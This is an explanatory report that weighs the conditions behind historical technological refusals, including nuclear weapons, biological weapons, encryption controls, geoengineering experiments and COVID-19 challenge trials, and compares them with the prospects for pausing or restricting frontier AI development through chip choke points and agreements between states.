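# Conditions behind successful technological refusals, and how frontier AI compares

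## What a technological refusal is and which conditions are said to explain it

A technological refusal is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and offers real benefit to whoever refuses it. A common example is human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, Lin (2026) found no scientific evidence that anyone had done it. Large AI models, by contrast, have been developed and widely used. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and CTV News reported that it had more than one billion active users by the end of July 2026.

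Researchers who study refusals want to know why people left some technologies alone but adopted others that looked just as dangerous. Much of this work aims to find out whether companies or governments could refuse, or at least delay, the most capable AI systems.

### Refusals, pauses, bans and abandoned projects

A technology can be refused only if somebody could have gone ahead with it. Human cloning seems to meet this condition. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the law professor Henry Greely (2020) pointed out that scientists had cloned human embryos since 2013 and had produced live cloned monkeys in 2018, yet Greely knew of nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby. Two scientists who cloned a horse in Chile told Castro (2026), in *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse*, that for humans "the only limitation is ethical".

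A refusal also requires a decision. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, surveys technologies that were delayed or never built. One of the delayed technologies is the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. This delay was not a refusal, because nobody had thought of the device earlier.

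The third requirement is that the refusing side gives something up, which separates refusal from abandonment. Engineers often abandon projects because the thing does not work, costs too much or does a job that another machine already does. Someone who drops a machine that does not work loses nothing and resists no temptation, so there is no refusal to explain, and counting such cases would make refusal look much easier than it is. An example from AI is the decision by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to end a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and move the money to more applied computing. That slowed some AI research, but it was a change of priorities and hardly a refusal.

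In practice, it can be hard to tell a refusal from a project dropped for other reasons. In some of the cases Maas found, officials stopped a project because they thought it unworkable. In others the cause was political instability or infighting between institutions, and in a few, people seem to have acted on real concern about risks, treaties or public pressure. Maas also warns that it is easy to assume, wrongly, that a weapon no one built could never have worked.

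A pause is a refusal that ends after a set time or once stated conditions are met. A moratorium is a pause that the parties formally agree on or that an authority imposes. A ban is a legal prohibition. It can enforce a refusal, but either can exist without the other. About 46 countries, less than a quarter of the total, have formally banned human cloning, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. There is no binding worldwide treaty either. Four years of talks at the United Nations ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration, which 84 states supported and 34 opposed, with 37 abstaining (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Still, there is no established case of a cloned child in the countries without a law. Conversely, the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but went on developing them in secret.

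A lasting refusal is one that most of those able to break it have kept to for decades. Counting only perfect refusals as successes would be too strict, because somebody nearly always breaks the rule.

### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. Each model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of numerical values, called parameters. Developers set these through training rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. This repeats over a vast body of data. Later stages reward the model for useful answers and for completing tasks.

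All this takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. A frontier training run links many of them so they work in effect as one machine. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a Texas site to train GPT-6 Astra, which it introduced in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

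Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips only calculate a response to what the user typed. A single response needs a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, though the total adds up across a billion users. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that training a frontier model and running a fast, interactive one "place different demands on infrastructure". OpenAI has designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, and plans to use it alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others.

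A refusal can aim at either the training of AI models or their use. A government could forbid the training of stronger models but let people keep using existing ones. A company could train a model and then decline to release it. Timing also matters because a finished model is a set of computer files. Once the developer publishes the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

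The two activities also feed into each other. Friar reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, and Astra was the company's first model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models. So a halt to large training runs would not by itself stop progress towards the next one, because developers could keep using their existing models to develop better methods until the halt ended.

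Private companies build nearly all frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among those in China. The companies sell access to their models and use the revenue to help pay for the next generation.

### Where the conditions come from

Commercial development of this kind was already a worry in one of the founding texts of the debate, an essay that Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could endanger the human species, because engineered organisms, microscopic machines and intelligent robots might all be able to copy themselves. He thought that people who escaped into space might well take their problems with them, and that defensive shields would be at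 least as dangerous as the threats. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The essay offers the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. Joy explains that these weapons would have taken great effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer without them. Joy also saw that the precedent might not apply to the new technologies. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would need only knowledge. Companies were also developing them for profit, while governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories.

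About 25 years later, Joy's point about profit describes frontier AI very well, but his point about materials does not fit, at least for training. He expected individuals and small groups to be able to use the dangerous technologies without large facilities, and no small group can assemble 100,000 GPUs. The point fits open-weight models better, because others can copy them once somebody has paid for the training.

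The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He said that these developments were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Whether a technology is inevitable is partly a question of fact, and past cases provide some evidence.

The research group AI Impacts set out to collect cases of technological refusal in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, to learn under what circumstances concern about harm to others can overcome a large, concrete incentive to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but declined to pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. These concerns might be ethical objections, risks to people who have no recourse, or risks that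 the decision-maker does not believe in. For each case, the researchers record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

The rule is narrow because many people fear that AI developers will be in this position, with the gains going to the company and much of the risk falling on everyone else. But it excludes, or at least casts doubt on, some important refusals. If the United States gave up biological weapons mainly for its own security, as Joy thought, then the downside fell on the country making the decision. It was still a refusal in the ordinary sense, since the country passed up a weapon it could have had.

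Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has investigated three cases in detail: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate to limit global warming), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts draws lessons from these cases in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. It gives most weight to social norms, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. It also points to accidents and scandals that opponents still cite decades later, and to regulators who are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Its main doubt about these cases is whether anyone in particular could have captured the benefits.

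Maas surveyed a wider range of cases, defining restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The candidates range from a 250-year firearms ban in Japan to the many nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered and then dropped. Maas later put the longlist at about 160 cases, many of which still need proper investigation. Restraint by a single actor seems to have been easier when a working product would take a long time to develop and had an uncertain payoff, with nothing profitable to sell along the way; when one institution controlled the whole line of work; or when the public disliked the idea. Maas thinks these features are weaker or missing in AI.

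### The conditions

Neither Joy, AI Impacts nor Maas offers a single list, and they do not weigh the same factors equally. Taken together, though, this literature suggests five conditions that should make a refusal more likely to happen and to last:

- Only a few states, companies or groups are capable of building the technology within a few years. Every additional one has to agree or be stopped, and a single holdout can destroy the others' reason for holding back.
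- The forgone benefit is modest, above all the capturable benefit, meaning the part that the actor deciding whether to proceed would itself receive. An actor with little to gain has little reason to resist a refusal or to break it later.
- The harm is visible, and observers can trace it to a particular technology and a particular maker or user. Damage that people can see moves voters and officials, and blame gives the maker a selfish reason to stop.
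- A substitute can provide most of what the refused technology would provide. Refusing then costs only the difference between the two, and the companies that sell the substitute may even lobby for the refusal.
- A taboo makes the act itself shameful, whatever its costs and benefits. People who feel that way do not reopen the question each time the potential gains go up, and anyone who breaks the taboo risks losing their standing among colleagues and the public.

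A sixth condition comes from arms control, the effort to limit weapons by agreement between rivals. The parties must be able to detect a breach. A state that cannot check on its rival has to consider that the rival may be cheating, and this suspicion can restart an arms race even if everyone has kept their word.

In an early account, Joy argued that such checking, or verification, gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology was fairly easy to verify because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separate, and because inspectors could look for bomb tests and measure radioactivity. With a technology that companies develop for ordinary commercial purposes, inspectors would have to examine proprietary research, and Joy expected strong resistance to that.

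The number of capable actors and the chance of detection mostly affect whether a refusal lasts once people want it. The other four conditions have more to do with whether anyone will want to refuse. Each of the six can be met in part, and a refusal may well survive without one or two of them.

The table lists the main historical cases for testing these ideas. The starting dates for nuclear power, geoengineering, challenge trials and chlorofluorocarbons come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

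| Case | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 to present | Several states built them; most national programmes ended without a bomb |
| Nuclear power | 1964 to present | Some countries rejected or restricted it; others kept building |
| Biological weapons | 1969 to present | Most states gave them up; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Geoengineering | 1974 to present | No large-scale use; opponents stopped several experiments |
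| Human challenge trials | 1974 to present | Rare; none for COVID-19 vaccines until after the first approvals |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1985 to present | Worldwide phase-out |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 to present | No established case |
| Heritable editing of human genes | 2012 to present | A scientist in China broke the norm in 2018 |

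## How many actors can build the technology

A refusal weakens quickly as the number of capable actors grows. Suppose each actor has a 5% chance of breaking the refusal in any given year and decides independently of the others. The probability that all *n* actors hold for the year is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three actors and 21% for thirty.

Adding years lowers the chance of success in the same way as adding actors. Three actors who keep a refusal for ten years must go thirty actor-years without a breach, so their chance is also 21%. Thirty actors have about one chance in five million of lasting the decade. They would match the three only if each had about a 0.5% chance of breaking the refusal in any year, a tenth of the original figure.

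The 5% figure is only an illustration, and in practice actors do not decide independently. When one country builds a weapon, its rivals gain a reason to build their own and learn that it can be done. If thirty actors did decide independently, one or two would break the refusal in an average year and the rest would keep refusing, but if breaches spread, the first may end the refusal for everyone.

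A refusal can also be easier to sustain when every builder needs a scarce input that few parties control, known as a choke point. Suppose thirty would-be builders all need an ingredient that only three companies sell, and each company has a 5% chance per year of selling it to one of them. The chance that nobody gets the ingredient in a given year is 86%, regardless of how many builders want it. The number of suppliers can therefore matter more than the number of people who want the technology.

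### Nuclear weapons

The choke point for nuclear weapons is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and raising that share to around 90% takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

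Nuclear knowledge was much harder to contain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, recounts how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Even with the spies' help, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and plants, and it did not test a bomb until 1949.

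By then the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, leaving only one supplier. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Controls came later, in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear materials, from 1974.

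President Kennedy predicted in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, dozens of countries could have built or acquired them, but only ten ever have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, estimated that states had undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Ten successes would be between a quarter and a third of those programmes.

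States gave up nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and Argentina and Brazil wound down rival programmes as civilian governments replaced military ones.

Sweden came closer to building nuclear weapons than most and had fewer obstacles. It had large deposits of low-grade uranium and a strong engineering industry. Its defence research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and the state then planned reactors that would run on natural uranium and could produce plutonium as well as energy. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Prime Minister Tage Erlander leaned towards the bomb at first, but the foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the party's women's federation opposed it.

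Erlander's government put off deciding whether to build a bomb. Officially, researchers could only study how to protect the country against nuclear attack, though some of what they learned would have been useful for building one. Meanwhile the costs rose. The United States offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden use it for peaceful purposes, which made producing plutonium at home look expensive, and officers began to worry that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Many Swedish planners also assumed that the United States would not let the Soviet Union overrun the country. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

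The choke point slowed Sweden's project but did not block it, since the country had its own uranium and could have built the plants. The delay gave opponents more than a decade to organise and gave the United States time to offer an alternative. Pakistan and North Korea show that a determined government can still build a bomb. There is also evidence that one breach leads to another. The Soviet Union built its bomb in answer to the American one, China in answer to both, India partly in answer to China, and Pakistan in answer to India. But most countries did not follow, so the refusal has lasted, with a few well-known exceptions.

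### The hydrogen bomb

In late 1949 only two countries could build a hydrogen bomb within a few years. A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary nuclear explosion to set off fusion. The first full American test, in 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

The Soviet test of 1949 led the physicist Edward Teller and others to press for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In October the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against one. Most of them thought the country should never make the weapon, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used one. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that if a country broke the pledge, a test would probably reveal the violation.

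President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. According to an official who was present, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and concluded that there was no choice. Soviet physicists had been working on it since before the American debate. They tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion in 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

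On the simple model, two actors would have had a 90% chance of getting through the year. The model fails here because each side's decision depended heavily on what it expected the other to do. Having fewer actors makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but two close rivals may fear each other more than thirty scattered countries would. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, races are also particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched.

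People can disagree about how much the case proves, because Truman never proposed the pledge to the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, later judged that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If Sakharov was right, an offer would have failed too.

### Encryption software

A different problem arises when the product is information. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, it was mostly a government activity. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad.

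The United States wanted encryption for itself but tried to limit who else had it, so the case tests whether a government can keep the number of capable actors small. According to Vermeer, the NSA first tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding encryption research. The agency then turned to arms-export rules, and once told a professional body for engineers that a cryptography symposium would violate them. Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking openly with academics, and for a while the two sides agreed that some national security review was legitimate.

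Over the next two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell strong versions abroad unless they qualified for an exemption, for example by keeping a spare key for authorised requests. But banks, hospitals and online shops increasingly needed the same software, and foreign competitors without such restrictions took some of the market. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated the release for about three years and brought no charges.

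After a critical National Academies report in 1996, new legislation, and court rulings on free speech, most of the controls were gone within a few years. Vermeer thinks they probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But the users who most worried the security agencies were motivated enough to get it anyway. The policy also weakened security at home, because designers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. Security researchers were still finding vulnerabilities from this decades later.

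Anyone who obtains a program can make unlimited copies of it, which is not true of a physical material such as plutonium. Vermeer accordingly finds that effective controls tend to concentrate on physical assets. AI involves both kinds of asset, since companies need scarce machines to train models, but the trained models are files that can be copied.

### Frontier AI: the companies and the chips

Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. Few companies can build the best current models, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. But far more people can run a model once someone publishes it, and matching any given model gets cheaper every year.

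Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability. But a company counts as a capable actor if it could reach the frontier within a few years, should it choose to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon plausibly qualify in the United States, as do Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax in China. This list of ten is surely incomplete. If each of ten independent actors had a 5% chance of breaking a refusal in a given year, the probability that all ten would keep to it for the year would be about 60%.

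But a government can bind its own companies, and if the United States and China both did so, the number of actors would fall to two. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a plan for restraint could start with an agreement between these two countries, each of which would bring in its allies. This is a much better starting point than dozens of equal powers, but it is also roughly where the United States and the Soviet Union stood in 1949. The two rivals distrust each other, and both expect the technology to bring a military advantage.

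AI chips are the obvious choke point. Barnett notes that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones, and that a handful of suppliers provide the chips' special memory and the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML sells the printing machines. Several proposals in Hatz's review would treat the chip supply as a counterpart to fissile material. One, "Chips for Peace", would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and limit other states' access to essential inputs.

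The US government already uses this choke point, though its aim is to stay ahead of China. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent them in third countries. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should keep remote access from undermining the existing limits on shipments.

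If the rule works, it should leave Chinese developers further behind. It may also make a joint refusal harder to reach. The Soviet Union turned down a plan that seemed to lock in its rival's lead, and China could see a chip agreement on American terms the same way. Export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would add suppliers and make the supply of chips harder for anyone to restrict.

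### How quickly others catch up

Companies behind the frontier are not far from it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by looking up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

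Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI put the average for open-weight models at four months in the first part of 2026. Its October figure for hacking skills, in *Open-weight models*, was six to seven months. Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

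Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All of these gaps are much shorter than the few years that separate a capable actor from an incapable one.

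The gap is surprisingly short given the large difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers save computing power partly by copying ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which open models catch up and the leaders then pull ahead again. A breach would spread in AI this way, because the first company to succeed shows the others that a method works and where to put their effort.

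Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from a stronger model and trains a weaker one on them. This takes little data by the field's standards. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold without closing it. Very small distilled models perform much worse than the original. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, and the smallest model distilled from it scored 28.9%.

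Distillation makes followers partly dependent on the leading companies. If those companies stopped improving their models, or offered the best ones only to selected customers, their rivals would lose some of their training material and many of their ideas. A pause among three or four American companies might therefore slow the rest of the field more than one would expect from counting independent actors. It would hardly stop the others, since Chinese companies do plenty of original research and would have strong reasons to use the time to catch up.

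### Running, copying and cheaper training

Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The GPU choke point therefore constrains whoever trains a model but hardly affects those who copy it. Each additional nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires more fissile material. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two other experts who make the same point about publishing a powerful model, a step for which they see no nuclear counterpart.

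Most Chinese AI companies release their models' parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Companies can stop releasing parameters, and in April Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. But one company's release is enough to make a capability widely available. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

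Training also gets easier as researchers find methods that need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. The table shows how each rate would reduce the number of chips needed to train a model that takes 100,000 today, if the type of chip and the length of the training run stayed the same.

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Chips needed at 60 times a year |
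|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | Fewer than 1 |

The figures in the right-hand column soon become absurd, which is a good reason to doubt that such a rate could last for years. Even the slow rate is worrying. After four divisions by 3, 100,000 chips become about 1,200, which many companies and some universities could afford. Better chips would reduce the number further.

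Better methods can make yesterday's frontier capabilities widely available, but the leaders use the same methods to build stronger models, so the group at the very front can stay small. For a refusal, it matters whether the danger lies in the newest model or in reaching a certain level of capability. If nobody should reach that level, the number of actors able to reach it grows for as long as research into better methods continues.

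Barnett also sees people as a scarce input. Still fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. AI systems that can do the research themselves would remove that limit, since anyone with a copy of one would need only enough chips to run it.

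## How much is given up, and by whom

Even a small group of capable actors will struggle to maintain a refusal if each could earn a fortune by breaking it. What an actor could earn (the capturable benefit) may be very different from what society loses (the forgone benefit). If a vaccine ends a pandemic a few months early, the world may save trillions of dollars, but the manufacturer earns only its profit on the doses.

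A simple formula for the temptation facing one actor is:

*T* = *sV* − *C* − *P*

*V* is the technology's total value per year, *s* is the share of it that the actor captures, and *C* is what the actor pays to build and run it. *P* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost, including fines, sanctions, lost customers and a ruined reputation. Harm to other people does not enter the formula unless somebody makes the actor pay for it.

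An actor with a positive *T* gains by going ahead. If *T* is negative even without a penalty, dropping the technology is abandonment, not refusal. Cases are most informative when *sV* is well above *C* and the actor still held back, because a law, a norm or a scruple must have made the difference.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering has enormous total value and low cost, so it is a good test of whether poor capture of that value can explain a refusal. In the most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release fine particles high in the atmosphere to reflect a small fraction of sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and the Earth cooled after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so temperatures could rise rapidly if the releases stopped after several decades.

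In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that geoengineering would directly cost $1–10 billion per year and bring worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion per year by mid-century. At the least favourable end of both ranges, a country that received a tenth of the benefit would gain $100 billion a year and pay $10 billion, leaving $90 billion before any penalty. Heninger also counts indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year worldwide, mainly from reduced solar power and possibly smaller harvests. A tenth of those would reduce the country's net gain to $80 billion. Counting only the direct cost, the country would break even with 1% of the benefit. The small share of the benefit that a single country would receive therefore cannot, on its own, explain why countries have held back.

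A tenth may be too generous, though, because Heninger's own estimate of a large country's net gain is only about $10 billion a year. The estimate is based on existing climate policies. Some large countries spend tens of billions of dollars a year on these policies and expect tens of billions more in net gains. If a country gains $10 billion after costs of $1–10 billion, it captures $11–20 billion, or 1.1–2% of the lowest worldwide benefit. The temptation is still positive, but a trade dispute or a modest risk of disrupted rainfall could cancel it.

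Heninger goes through the other possible actors as well, and most of them have a weak case for acting alone.

| Actor | What it could gain | What weakens the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| A global group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | The members would have to agree on something controversial |
| A large country | About $10 billion a year, net | Too little research to know that the risks are small |
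| A coastal city | Avoided flood losses, which for some cities exceed the full cost | Levees and dikes cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection for a business with annual profits of $10–25 billion | Gains barely cover the costs, and a backlash could close important markets |

The full price may also rule out more actors than the annual costs alone would. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), aviation specialist Wake Smith said that a programme limited to the polar regions would need about $15 billion for airports before it could start, and that only the largest economies could afford this. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

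Governments can also delay deployment without losing much, because most of the benefit would come around mid-century and the particles would start to work within months or years. AI Impacts is therefore unsurprised that nobody has deployed the technology. But this does not explain the shortage of research, which would be cheap and would let governments learn whether the option is safe.

### Two cancelled experiments

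Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments were the next step, but opponents stopped the two best-known ones.

The first was part of a British project called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its researchers planned to pump 150 litres of water, about two bathtubs' worth, through a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a deserted field. The water would contain no reflective particles. They wanted to see how the balloon and its tether moved so that they could improve computer models of a system twenty times as tall. More than fifty organisations signed a petition against the test, partly because they feared that politicians would use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions.

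Matt Watson, who led the project, announced the cancellation on 16 May 2012 in *Testbed news* (2012), a post on the blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, and gave three reasons. No international agreement covered this kind of work, and Watson felt that even a harmless demonstration of the technology was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. Somebody had also applied for a patent on the delivery system before the project began, and most of the team learned the details only a year into it. Resolving both problems would take so long that the results would no longer be much use. According to Physics World, the main funder had not given the go-ahead either. The petition may have made everyone more cautious, but it was clearly not the only cause.

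The second experiment, Harvard University's SCoPEx, would have released a small quantity of particles in the stratosphere and measured how they behaved. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all sat on the project's advisory committee, says it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind in the world. The researchers planned to first test the balloon platform over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021.

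On 24 February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents indigenous Saami organisations in four countries, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking the committee to cancel the flight. In their letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they argued that a test of the equipment could not be separated from the project's purpose. They also objected that the researchers had not consulted the Swedish government or the Saami, and that the committee had no Swedish member. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation suspended the test that April after public pressure. David Keith, one of the two professors behind SCoPEx, considered moving it to the United States.

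Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock wrote in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team had suspended work in August 2023 and that the other professor, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) published its final report in March 2024. In an email to the news outlet E&E, quoted in Scientific American, Keutsch said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues" and mentioned lessons about governance and engagement. The letter probably did a lot to stop the Swedish flight, but its part in ending the project three years later is harder to judge.

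In both cases, the people who had to give something up could have gained almost none of the trillions of dollars at stake. The SPICE team had agreed to publish its results and not to profit from them. Universities and research councils would have gained knowledge and some prestige, but they risked losing much public goodwill. Countries with billions to gain never had to make a decision, because the research that might have tempted them never happened. A technology is much easier to stop at this stage than after someone has started earning money from it.

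That may be changing for geoengineering. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). A government's cost of billions of dollars would be Stardust's revenue, and the company has hired a Washington lobbying firm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a Reykjavik summit on climate intervention that more than 250 people attended in October 2026. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), states and companies are increasingly pursuing these technologies for a strategic edge, which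 would raise the share of the value that each expects to keep.

### Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

Human challenge trials involved companies that already had a product to sell. In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they infect the volunteers on purpose, which takes fewer people and less time. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to join challenge trials for COVID-19. Even so, the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

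Heninger estimates the money and lives lost to this caution in the challenge-trials part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). The ordinary trials took about four months from July 2020, and challenge trials could have taken two. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so shortening it by two months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. The country accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests a worldwide saving of $3.2–7.2 trillion. An estimate based on how much American deaths fell once vaccines were available is only 20,000 lives saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated the time saved at one to eight months.

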